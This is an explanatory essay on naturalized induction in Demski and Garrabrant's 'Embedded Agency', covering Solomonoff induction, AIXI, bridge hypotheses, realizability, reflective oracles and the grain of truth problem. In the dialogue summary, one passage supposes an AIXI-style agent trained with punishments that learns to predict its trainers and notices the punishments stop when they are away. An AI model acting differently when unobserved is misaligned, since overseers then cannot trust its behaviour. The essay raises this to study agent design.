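# Naturalized induction in Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency"

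## What was naturalized induction before "Embedded Agency"?

Naturalized induction is the problem of how a reasoner can learn about a world that contains the reasoner and computes it. Induction here means what it ordinarily does in the philosophy of science, which is predicting what comes next, and guessing at the laws behind it, from a finite record of observations. "Naturalized" means that the reasoner has to treat itself as part of nature, governed by the same laws as everything else it studies. The name comes from a series of posts on the forum LessWrong around the start of 2014. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant later listed the problem under "embedded world-models" in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay they had first posted in 2018.

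Since the 1960s, theorists have had a mathematical ideal of induction that, in a precise sense, learns any pattern a computer could produce. But the learner in this ideal is outside the world it learns about. The problem of naturalized induction arose because nobody knew how to adapt the ideal to a learner inside that world.

### An ideal reasoner outside the world

The ideal is Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, presents it as a game between an agent and an environment. Every turn the environment sends the agent one bit, and the agent has to say how likely it is that the next bit will be a 1. The environment can be any computer program that prints bits. The agent doesn't know which program it faces, so it starts with all of them and gives each program p the weight

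w(p) = 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, written for some fixed universal computer. Each extra bit of length halves the weight. This is Ockham's razor with a number attached, and the number comes from counting: there are 2^N strings of N bits, so any particular long program can only get a tiny share.

After each observation, the agent learns by discarding every program that printed something else or stopped printing. It then predicts using the weights of the remaining programs. Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight. If it prints a 1 next and the longer one prints a 0, the agent puts probability 8/9 on a 1.

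Solomonoff proved in 1978 that when a computable probability distribution generates the bits, these predictions converge to the true probabilities. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains that the proof relies on a property called dominance, meaning that the weighted mixture always gives a sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the true environment gives it. The mixture's predictions can therefore be worse than the true probabilities by only a bounded total amount, however many bits it predicts.

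In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's agent, which only observes, into AIXI, an ideal agent that also acts. Each turn, AIXI sends an action to the environment and gets back an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the actions so far and return the next observation and reward, again with more weight on shorter programs. AIXI looks ahead to a fixed horizon, works out the expected reward of each available course of action, and takes the first step of the best one.

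Both agents are dualistic, or Cartesian, meaning that the theory places them outside their environment and they interact with it only through fixed channels. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons, and has no reason to think the game is simulating the player. Nothing that happens in the game can change how the player chooses.

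Every world that the agent considers is a program, but no program can carry out Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that, in practice, nobody could build an AI system that uses Solomonoff induction, only one that approximates it. More importantly for naturalized induction, none of the worlds AIXI considers contains AIXI, because a computable world cannot contain an uncomputable agent. No amount of evidence could therefore lead AIXI to the hypothesis that it is part of its world.

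(There is a wrinkle here for readers who know some computability theory. When theorists allow random environments, they usually admit every distribution that a computer can approximate from below. Solomonoff's mixture has that property too, according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), so it belongs to its own class of hypotheses. Its turn-by-turn predictions are harder to compute than that. And AIXI as a whole agent stays outside: Wyeth and Hutter point out that its actions don't come from its own belief distribution, and that it is harder to compute than any environment it considers.)

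### Cai and the bridge hypotheses

Rob Bensinger, who wrote the LessWrong posts from the ideas of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) that Solomonoff induction fails as a foundation because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable. The leading theories of induction give a reasoner no way to treat its own computing as one more process in the world, and a practical approximation that needed only finite computing power would have the same defect.

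What would a reasoner need instead? Bensinger's toy example is Cai, an imaginary agent that sees nothing but coloured patches. They arrive in groups of four:

- cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow
- cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

Cai has to predict the next group of patches. It starts by believing that it is the black tile in the middle of a closed 3×3 grid. Every tile is black, white or gray, and changes by fixed laws that depend only on the tiles immediately to its south, west, north and east. Since Cai has four such neighbours, it guesses that each group of patches represents them in that order.

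That still leaves open which colour goes with which shade. An answer to that question is a bridge hypothesis, a belief that links the agent's experiences to physical states in its model of the world. Two packages of bridge and physics fit what Cai has seen:

- **Hypothesis A** has the simpler bridge. Cyan is black, yellow is white and magenta is gray, without exception. The physics is fiddly. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile caught between a white one and a gray one turns black. A black tile caught between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile, in which case it stays black.
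- **Hypothesis B** has the simpler physics. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades and nothing else ever changes. The bridge pays for this with an exception: a gray tile to the north looks cyan to Cai, as though it were black.

The two hypotheses explain the third group of patches differently. Its northern patch is cyan. Under Hypothesis A, the northern tile really did turn black for a moment, and under Hypothesis B, it was gray and Cai misperceived it. Both hypotheses account for all sixteen patches, but they put different tiles in the corners that Cai can't see and predict different colours from here on. Cai's next prediction therefore depends on the bridge, so Cai can't leave it to be settled later.

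A sensible prior for Cai has to penalize complexity in both the physics and the bridge. If it penalized only complex physics, Cai could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule tying each of its atoms to some elaborate experience. The physics would be trivial, and all the explanation would be in the bridge. If it penalized only complex bridges, the best theory would be that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like Cai's sensations, which would leave hardly any physics to learn. Nobody had a principled way to weigh the two penalties against each other, and Bensinger (2014), in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, lists getting the relative penalties wrong as one of the risks of the approach.

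In that post, Bensinger also considers dropping bridges altogether. An agent needs something to connect its perceptions to its world-model, or it would collect data and never learn from it. The only possible way he names to avoid bridges is updateless decision theory, which does away with updatable hypotheses, but he says he doesn't understand it well enough to say whether it helps.

AIXI does have a kind of bridge. It identifies its experiences with the output of whatever program is running the world, and it can never revise that rule. The standard illustration of the problem is a robot controlled by AIXI that considers dropping an anvil on its own hardware. AIXI can only predict which bits will come down its sensory channel afterwards. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then halts is longer than some program that reproduces the same history and continues, so AIXI expects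 to keep receiving bits.

*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue, and the character who defends AIXI has decent replies. One is to train the agent with small punishments whenever it goes near an anvil. But the agent would learn to predict what its trainers punish, and might notice that the punishments stop when the trainers are away. Another is that AIXI could predict death as an endless run of zeros. Bensinger's side concedes that it sometimes could. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a sequence that runs down to zero and stays there is a good guess, but a robot's experiences just before a fatal accident won't usually taper off so neatly. An AIXI enthusiast can also fairly say that no learner knows about anvils before it has some evidence about them. Bensinger objects that humans get their evidence by watching what happens to other people and counting themselves as the same kind of thing, whereas AIXI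 has no hypothesis under which it is the same kind of thing as anything it observes.

These arguments are not theorems. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter still described AIXI's failures of this kind as "commonly asserted", and they wrote their paper to find out which ones they could prove. The positive proposal had even less support. In the dialogue, the speaker for Bensinger's side proposes a prior that favours simple lawful universes joined to the agent's data by simple bridges. When the defender objects that nobody has shown mathematically that such a prior would do better, the speaker agrees that this is a completely reasonable worry.

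The Cai example has a further limitation. Cai believes it is one tile in a nine-tile world, but a single tile in such a world couldn't do Cai's reasoning. Either Cai's thinking happens outside the grid, which is dualism again, or the world is far more complicated than Cai supposes. The example shows how an agent could connect its experiences to a world, but not how the agent could fit inside one.

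### Soares's three open questions

Nate Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, tried to formalize the part about fitting inside. He didn't propose a solution, but wanted to state the problem as precisely as Solomonoff had stated his. Formalizing Solomonoff's problem had produced useful conceptual tools, such as the prior that favours short programs, and Soares expected that formalizing the naturalized problem would produce similar ones. A formal statement has to specify what counts as an environment, how to score an agent's predictions in it, and how much each environment counts towards the total. In Solomonoff's game, the environments are all programs, each wrong prediction gets a logarithmic penalty, and each program p has weight 2^(−ℓ(p)). Soares finds that all three choices are still open for an agent inside its world.

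*Which environments could a given algorithm find itself in?* "All programs" is now a strange answer, because almost no program contains a running copy of the algorithm. Keeping only the programs that embed it would require a satisfactory definition of "embed", which nobody has. The set also has to include the real world. Known physics looks computable to any desired precision, but it could turn out to be wrong, as Newtonian physics did. A reasoner meant to outdo its designers at science shouldn't have their physics built into its list of possibilities.

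It is unclear what counts as predicting well for an embedded agent. In Solomonoff's setup, the agent's actions don't affect the bits it receives. An embedded agent might build a new sensor or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict. Should it get credit for that? The environment can also alter the agent, so the boundary between the predictor and what it predicts may move during the test.

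The weights should still favour simple worlds, but program length measures the simplicity of programs. If the possible realities are some other kind of object, researchers need a new measure of simplicity.

Soares shows that restricting Solomonoff induction enough to make it computable doesn't avoid these questions. An inductor is computable if it considers only programs that are shorter than some length l and run for at most t steps between one turn and the next. But to make a prediction, it has to simulate many such programs for up to t steps each, which takes more than t steps in total. With about a thousand programs and t set at 1,000, it could need around a million steps per turn. A world that contains the inductor has to carry out this computation as part of its own, so the world also runs for more than t steps per turn. The inductor excluded all such worlds at the start, so it assigns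 probability zero to its own existence. Raising t doesn't help, because the inductor's running time grows with it.

This example supports Bensinger's diagnosis better than the anvil does, because it doesn't require guessing what the agent would find simple. The problem remains even if the reasoner is computable. Solomonoff induction works by being bigger than its environment, which is impossible for an agent that is part of that environment. Soares concludes that an embedded agent will have to reason about worlds it cannot compute, which leads to the theory of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from what one already believes).

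Acting raises the same difficulty. In Soares's game Heating Up, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, which requires a lot of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The payoff therefore depends on how hard the agent thinks as well as on what it does. Hutter's framework can't express this, because its environments respond only to the agent's outputs, not to the heat from its computation.

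### Which parts of the world are the agent?

Soares left "embed" undefined, and Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, argued in 2017 that much depends on the definition. He described the core of naturalized induction as a type mismatch. An agent's observations are mental items, such as numbers or strings of symbols, while its models of the world describe physical items, such as atoms. To learn from an observation, the agent has to discard the world-models in which nobody makes that observation. Suppose it begins with five equally likely worlds. Two contain no agents, and a third contains an agent that observes something else. The remaining two each get probability 1/2. This calculation is easy once someone has specified which pieces of matter are agents and what they observe, but there is no general rule for doing so.

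Oesterheld's example One Button Per World shows the harm the step can do. There are two possible worlds, each with an agent alone in a room with a button. The two agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button produces 1 unit of value in world 1 and −50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is you, in the sense that it runs your algorithm, and you have to decide whether to press the button.

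If the agent in world 2 also counts as you, you can't rule out world 2. At equal prior probabilities, pressing is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−50) = −24.5, so you shouldn't press the button. If the agent in world 2 is similar to you but doesn't count as you, world 2 contains nobody with your observations, so you rule it out and pressing is worth +1. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges it by what it is evidence for, agree on both verdicts, so the decision depends only on whether a particular physical system is an instance of a particular algorithm.

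Oesterheld suspected that such questions have no objectively true answer, since there seems to be no way to test an answer. Comparing behaviour isn't enough, because two sorting programs can return the same output for every list while using quite different algorithms. He therefore suggested avoiding the question with an agent that adds an imaginary, non-physical copy of itself to every world-model and reasons as if it were that copy. The agent never has to locate itself in the physical world, because by stipulation it is present in every world-model. However, it can no longer learn anything from the fact that it exists. In One Button Per World it refuses to press even when world 2 very obviously contains no version of it, and Oesterheld wasn't sure what to make of that.

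## How did the essay recast the problem, and why does it begin with realizability?

Soares and Oesterheld worked on naturalized induction as a problem in its own right, while Demski and Garrabrant treated it as one of several difficulties for any agent that is part of its world.

Demski and Garrabrant published the essay in late 2018 as a series of illustrated slides on LessWrong, with a longer text on the blog of Soares's institute, MIRI. The part titled *Embedded World-Models* includes naturalized induction. Its forum version has a note about 15 slides added after publication, on 10 November, and a comment about a major update with new material on self-reference and games. In 2019 the whole series became a single paper with numbered sections.

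*Embedded Agency* opens with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. He is a dualistic agent, and AIXI is a good theory of how he works. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no fixed channels to it, is smaller than it, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else in it. She can also think about herself and try to improve. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they really understand Alexei and want to understand Emmy equally well.

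Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four groups: how she can choose actions, model the world, build successors that share her goals, and keep her own parts from working against her. Naturalized induction belongs to the second group, embedded world-models.

### Seven problems with one cause

Four years earlier, MIRI had divided the subject differently. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, put two problems under the heading "realistic world-models". One was naturalized induction, which they posed as Soares's three open questions about environments, scoring and simplicity. The other was ontology identification, the problem of finding, in an agent's model of the world, the things its goals refer to. Suppose you rate a system by how much diamond there is after it has acted, where diamond means a particular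 arrangement of atoms. If the system's world-model is a program that simulates atoms, you know roughly what to look for. If the program simulates quantum physics, it is much less clear which parts of it correspond to atoms. Logical uncertainty was a separate topic in this agenda, at the same level as decision theory.

The essay puts all of these into one group of seven:

- realizability, or grain of truth: the real world isn't among the agent's hypotheses
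- logical uncertainty
- high-level models, which deal in things like tables and chairs
- multi-level models, which describe the same world at several levels of detail
- ontological crises, in which the things an agent values turn out to be missing from its better models
- naturalized induction
- anthropic reasoning, which is about how many copies of oneself exist

Ontological crises are the nearest thing on this list to the agenda's ontology identification.

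The items on the list all concern an agent that is part of the world and smaller than it. An agent bigger than its environment can keep an exact model of it, or of each candidate environment if it is unsure which one it faces, and think through every course of action. An embedded agent can't straightforwardly do any of this. A complete model of its world would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent.

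That argument only rules out exact models. A reader of the forum version asked whether an agent could use a low-resolution model of itself, as people seem to do when they imagine how a conversation will go. Another reader replied that this requires the agent to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which is a problem of logical uncertainty. If so, an embedded agent has to solve naturalized induction and logical uncertainty together, although the 2014 agenda had separated them.

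The new arrangement also changes what looks hard about naturalized induction. In 2014, the problem was that the set of possible environments was too big, because it should have included only environments that contain the agent. In the essay, the more serious problem is that the true environment may not be in the agent's set. If Emmy can't store even one complete and correct hypothesis, finding the right simplicity prior over complete hypotheses won't help her much.

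"Embedded Agency" may also have changed the meaning of "naturalized induction", which it defines as the problem of learning world-models that include yourself. In 2014 the name could cover a lot more. In a LessWrong discussion that year, one participant argued that updateless decision theory might help with bridge hypotheses but would leave most of naturalized induction unsolved. The unsolved parts included the prior over universes, reasoning about both physical laws and high-level objects, self-reference, and learning from observations when nothing fixes in advance what counts as the agent's senses. Another participant had taken Bensinger's posts to describe a narrower problem, and asked whether solving everything on that list wouldn't get us most of the way to building a general AI.

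In his January 2014 wiki article *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger counts bridge hypotheses, anthropics and the choice of a range of hypotheses as subproblems of naturalized induction. He treats logical uncertainty as a different angle on the larger problem of choosing an AI's hypotheses and priors.

The essay seems to use "naturalized induction" more narrowly than these earlier accounts did. The term now refers to little more than the agent's place in its own model, while multi-level models, self-reference and anthropics are separate topics. The essay calls the broad problem "embedded world-models" and adds logical uncertainty to it. This is an interpretation, since Demski and Garrabrant don't discuss the older usage, and the 2014 discussion shows that people already disagreed about how much the name covered. The difference matters for judging later results, because a theorem about self-reference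 could count as progress on the broad problem of 2014 and still leave the essay's narrower problem open.

### How much a learner can lose

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible worlds and learns by ruling some of them out. This works best if the true world is on the list. Realizability is the assumption that it is, meaning that the learner's prior gives some probability to the environment that produces the observations. Demski and Garrabrant begin with realizability because it is the first thing an agent loses by being smaller than its world, and many of the guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it.

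One important guarantee survives. Suppose a learner predicts with a weighted mixture M of hypotheses, and gives the hypothesis h a prior weight of π(h). Write h(e) for the probability that h gives to a whole sequence of observations e. The mixture's probability for e is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as big as any one term:

M(e) ≥ π(h) · h(e)

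Now score each predictor by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. This is its loss in bits, and lower is better. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss(M) ≤ loss(h) + log₂(1/π(h))

If h has a prior weight of 1/1024, the last term is 10, so h can out-predict the mixture by at most 10 bits in total, no matter how many observations there are.

Suppose that h predicts every bit of a sequence correctly and with certainty, while the rest of the mixture treats the bits as fair coin flips. At the start, the odds are 1023 to 1 against h. Each observation doubles the odds in its favour, so after ten observations h has about half of the total weight. By then the mixture has lost about 9 bits. It can lose only one more, however long the sequence continues, because its predictions get closer and closer to those of h. In general, the mixture's loss compared with h is the logarithm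 of the factor by which h's weight has grown, and that weight can't exceed 1.

(The essay gives the bound as log π(h), which is a negative number. A reader's derivation under the forum version supplies the missing minus sign.)

This derivation doesn't require h to be true, so Demski and Garrabrant say we shouldn't necessarily describe AIXI as assuming that the world is computable. Its prior is what you get by feeding random coin flips to a universal computer as a program. The program can make the computer use later flips as a source of randomness, so the prior covers random processes as well as deterministic ones. AIXI will predict nearly as well as any computable predictor, whatever the world is like, so the computability assumption applies to the predictors we compare it with rather than to the world.

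### What goes wrong without realizability

Predicting nearly as well as the best hypothesis on your list is not very useful if every hypothesis on the list is bad. Suppose a learner watches repeated flips of a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 1/4 or that it does so with probability 3/4. The two hypotheses start at even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 3/4 hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so after d more heads than tails the odds are 3^d to 1.

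When heads are five ahead, the odds are 243 to 1 in favor of the 3/4 hypothesis, so the learner is more than 99% sure of it. When tails are five ahead, it is equally sure of the 1/4 hypothesis. With a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails is a random walk, and with probability 1 it reaches both +5 and −5 infinitely often. So the learner keeps switching between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. The difference tends to widen as the flips accumulate, so the learner spends a growing share of its time very confident and wrong.

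The bounded-loss result still holds. Each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2, so neither can beat the mixture by more than 1 bit. But in the long run the mixture loses about a fifth of a bit per flip compared with someone who knows the coin is fair, so its total loss grows without limit.

The first failure on the essay's list is endless oscillation. The second is poor calibration, which the same example shows. Whenever the learner is sure of the 3/4 hypothesis, it gives heads a probability of about 75%, but heads comes up half the time. Third, estimates of statistics such as the mean can be arbitrarily bad. Estimates of latent variables, quantities the learner infers but never observes, can also be bad. Finally, the learner may get causes wrong. For instance, if none of its models includes rain, it might conclude that umbrellas make the streets wet.

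For the coin, the remedy is to add a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair. Emmy can't do the same for the world if the missing hypothesis is too big for her to hold. (It might not be. The essay later considers an agent that knows the true laws and starting conditions but can't work out most of what follows from them. Whether such an agent "has" the right hypothesis is a question about logical uncertainty.)

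Actions are a further problem. A predictor finds out after every observation how well each of its hypotheses did. An agent finds out only about the actions it took, so a false hypothesis about some other action can go untested forever. Does AIXI act well without realizability? Demski and Garrabrant answer that we don't know. They mention two optimality results for its actions, both of which assume realizability:

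- If the environment really is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward. This is close to being true by definition.
- A modified AIXI uses Thompson sampling, which means that it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if that one were true. This agent does as well as possible in the long run, in a certain technical sense, provided that the environment behaves like some program with access to random bits.

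The main worry is that AIXI explains rational behaviour by imagining an agent much bigger than its world, not that our universe might be uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer complaining that nobody could run AIXI, and they side with the theorist who replies that an abstract model is meant to help us understand something. But AIXI doesn't help us understand Emmy, because it doesn't have her problems. She can't solve them by approximating AIXI with fewer resources.

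Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for agents inside the world, with foundations as strong as those Bayesianism gives agents outside it. They consider one existing proposal, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" from 2012, which puts the agent in the environment. But it measures the agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a super-intelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and chooses which agent to insert. An embedded agent can't use that standpoint to work out how it should think.

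Some readers doubted that the theory "Embedded Agency" seeks could exist. A long comment under the forum version argues that theories of ideal belief get their content from a standpoint outside the agents they are used to judge. Such a theory recommends searching through all the strategies an agent could follow in practice and following the best one. The agent usually can't do that search in practice. Any comparison of models that it can do is already part of one of the strategies, so the ideal only describes the extra benefit of doing what the agent can't. On this view, calling a practical reasoner an approximation of Solomonoff induction is like saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule "consult every possible chess player and weight their moves by past performance".

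Another reader offered chess as a further counterexample. Searching the entire game tree is hopeless, but searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works well, so an unusable ideal can still suggest a usable method. The objector replied that there are many ways to approximate the same ideal, some much better than others, and that the ideal can't explain why. That seems right, and it counts against using AIXI as a guide to building anything. It is less of a problem for the essay, because Demski and Garrabrant already think AIXI is the wrong ideal for Emmy. But they still have to show that an ideal for agents inside their environment would be more informative.

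### Three paragraphs and a question

The essay spends fewer than 200 words on naturalized induction itself. In the 2019 paper, this passage comes near the end of a section called "High-level models", after a discussion of tables, chairs and human values, but the heading doesn't describe it well. MIRI's blog text has the same paragraphs in the same place, with no heading. They introduce another difficulty with embedded world-models, which is that the model has to include the agent.

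The passage attributes the problem's difficulty to Oesterheld's type mismatch between mental and physical things, then describes two ways an agent can picture its place in the world. In the first, which AIXI uses, the environment has a slot for the agent. AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs and leave out where those actions come from. People may well think this way by instinct, but we can also take a physical view, in which the agent has no slot and is just more matter.

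The other way is for the agent to represent separately what it knows about itself by introspection, what the universe might be like, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. Bensinger gave Cai this structure, with colours, tiles and a rule for matching them.

Demski and Garrabrant don't endorse it. They say there are interesting questions about how it could work, but they doubt whether it is the right structure at all, since it certainly isn't how they imagine babies learning. This passing remark is a weak argument, because a theory of ideal learning needn't describe how babies learn. They raise a deeper doubt when they suggest that the philosopher Thomas Nagel would say this approach relies on "views from nowhere". Each hypothesis describes a world as if from outside, which they call "perhaps a strange thing to do" without elaborating.

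The three-part structure is especially strange because Demski and Garrabrant reject Orseau and Ring's approach on the grounds that an embedded agent can't step outside the universe. Yet the structure has the agent imagine each possible universe from outside and then look for itself in it. AIXI avoids that search because its hypotheses are about its own stream of observations, but this leaves AIXI itself out of the world. The essay doesn't offer an alternative to these two approaches.

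### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In late 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a formal theory of naturalized induction that doesn't need realizability. Kosoy discusses it in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022). The theory uses infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe some regularities in the world and leave the rest open, so the agent never needs a complete description of a world bigger than itself.

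The physicalist version adds beliefs about the outputs of programs. The agent combines these with its beliefs about physics to infer which programs the universe is running, including its own. This inference replaces a bridge hypothesis.

Kosoy holds that asking whether the universe is running a program is meaningful only if the agent is uncertain about the program's result in a way that no single probability distribution can express. The answer for 2 + 2, for example, is always yes. With ordinary probabilities, the theory would give much the same answer for every program.

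Awkwardly, the theory only allows preferences under which running an extra program never makes things worse, so its agents can't simply prefer that nobody runs a simulation of someone in pain.

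## Can an agent's beliefs include agents like itself?

So far, realizability has been a problem because the true world may be too big for Emmy to represent. *Embedded Agency* raises another problem that more memory wouldn't solve. Emmy's beliefs are part of the world they describe, so a change in her beliefs can change the world.

The simplest case is the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Demski and Garrabrant turn this into a story in which you have to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see your map and build the road to prove it wrong. You could know everything about the builders and the terrain and still be unable to draw an accurate map, because whatever route you drew, they would build a different one.

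Suppose two people are trying to win at rock-paper-scissors, and each can predict the other's move. If the first is going to play rock, the second will play paper, but the first will predict this and play scissors instead, and so on. Whatever pair of moves they foresee, at least one player will want to change their move.

This makes realizability a different sort of assumption in games. If you train a machine-learning system to forecast rain, you can assume that its hypotheses include the true weather process. That assumption is probably false, but it isn't contradictory, since the weather doesn't depend on the forecast. In rock-paper-scissors, it can be contradictory to assume that both players have the true hypothesis about each other and act on it.

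Game theory usually handles this problem by letting the players randomize. If both play rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, both can know this and neither can do better by changing. Game theorists call such a combination of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach splits the world into players and everything else, which they consider almost as bad as dualism. It also assumes the players know what their world is like, without explaining how they could have learned it.

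### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed how learning can lead to equilibrium. In their model, players play the same game repeatedly. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. If every prior gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use (a "grain of truth"), play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

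The theorem assumes the grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains a best response for a player whose prior covers the whole class.

Small classes of this kind are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One version never defects first. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. But if you add tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

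Adding the missing strategy is not enough to fix this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the addition changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may now be missing too. The class has to contain the best responses to itself from the start. Several impossibility theorems suggested that no large class could do this.

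### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

The players can't just run each other's programs, because the first program would run the second, which would run the first, and neither would ever finish.

Computability theorists sometimes imagine giving a program an oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. The usual oracles form a hierarchy in which the first answers questions about ordinary programs, the second about programs that use the first, and so on. No oracle in the hierarchy can answer questions about programs that use that same oracle.

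A reflective oracle can. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define it by how it answers one type of question: is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p? M can flip coins and can consult the same oracle. If M is certain to halt with a 0 or a 1, the rules are:

- if the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes
- if the probability is below p, the oracle answers no
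- if the probability is exactly p, either answer is allowed, and the oracle may randomize

Let D be a program that queries whether D itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

The oracle can't be correct by always giving the same answer. If it always answers yes, D always outputs 0, so its probability of outputting 1 is zero and the answer should have been no. If it always answers no, D always outputs 1, and the answer should have been yes.

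But suppose the oracle answers yes with probability q, so that D outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is less than 1/2, D's probability is above 1/2 and the rules require a yes every time. If q is more than 1/2, they require a no every time. Both contradict the assumed q, so q must be 1/2. D then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow a coin flip.

If the oracle printed the exact probability that D outputs 1, instead of answering yes or no, the liar paradox would return, because D could output 1 whenever the printed number was 1/2 or less and 0 otherwise.

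The oracle also has to be consistent about every program at once, including programs that ask about programs that ask about D. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. Their proof starts from a guess, which consists of two infinite lists. One gives the oracle's probability of answering yes to each question, and the other gives each program's probability of outputting 1. They then correct the guess by looking one step ahead:

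- A program that is about to flip a fair coin gets the average of the probabilities listed for its two possible continuations.
- A program that is about to consult the oracle gets a similar average, weighted by the listed probability of a yes.
- The probability of a yes to a question about M and p becomes 1 if M's listed probability is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

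Because of the last rule, a guess can have many acceptable corrections. A guess that is one of its own corrections gives a reflective oracle, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one. (John Nash used the finite-dimensional theorem in 1950 to prove that equilibria exist.)

The theorem applies only because the oracle can randomize. On a graph of the oracle's probability of a yes against D's probability of a 1, the oracle's rule jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, while D's behaviour is a straight line sloping down. Without randomization, the jump would leave a gap, and D's line could pass through it without meeting the rule. Randomizing fills the gap with a vertical segment that the line has to cross.

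An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions by asking a single question. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75. It asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

where u(a) is the value of action a. Here the probability is 0.375. The oracle answers that this is not above 1/2, so the agent takes action 0. If the payoffs depend on a second agent, the second agent's program is just another part of the calculation, and it can refer back to the first agent's program. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only consistent oracle for that game makes both agents play heads half the time.

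Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has to give them a list of the players, which deals with the complaint that game theory treats agents as special. But the oracle determines which equilibrium they play, and for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it. If two drivers have to choose a side of the road, one oracle puts both on the left and another puts both on the right. The drivers choose the same side because they share an oracle, without having learned anything about each other.

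### Learning with a reflective prior

To learn, the agents need a prior. Leike and colleagues fix a reflective oracle and consider every environment that a program with access to it can simulate. They give these environments Solomonoff-style weights and prove that the class contains both the weighted mixture and a best strategy for each environment, with the oracle breaking ties between equally good actions. An environment that contains other agents with the same sort of prior is therefore also in the class and has positive weight, so the bound on a Bayesian learner's losses covers it. AIXI's class, by contrast, leaves out every world that contains AIXI.

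The oracle assigns output probabilities even to programs that might never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. Dividing the remaining probability between the two outputs turns every program into a hypothesis whose probabilities sum to 1. It also obscures which programs halt, and Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can decide halting by consulting whichever reflective oracle it is given.

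They also show how to construct a reflective oracle. At stage k, an ordinary program writes answers to the first k questions, to a precision of 2^(−k), and tests them by running the programs the questions are about for k steps. If it can't extend the answers consistently, it goes back and tries others. The answers eventually converge, so the oracle is limit computable, which means that an ordinary program can get as close as you like to its answers but can't tell how close it is.

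A grain of truth isn't always enough for agents to learn to play well. In Matching Pennies, suppose player 1, who wins when the coins match, keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round, player 1 by always playing heads and player 2 by playing the opposite of player 1's pattern. But the players don't know what game they are in, and each has a prior that assigns a high probability to getting zero reward forever if it departs from its routine. Neither departs, so neither learns that this is false. Leike and colleagues prove that Bayesian agents with reflective priors can get stuck in this way.

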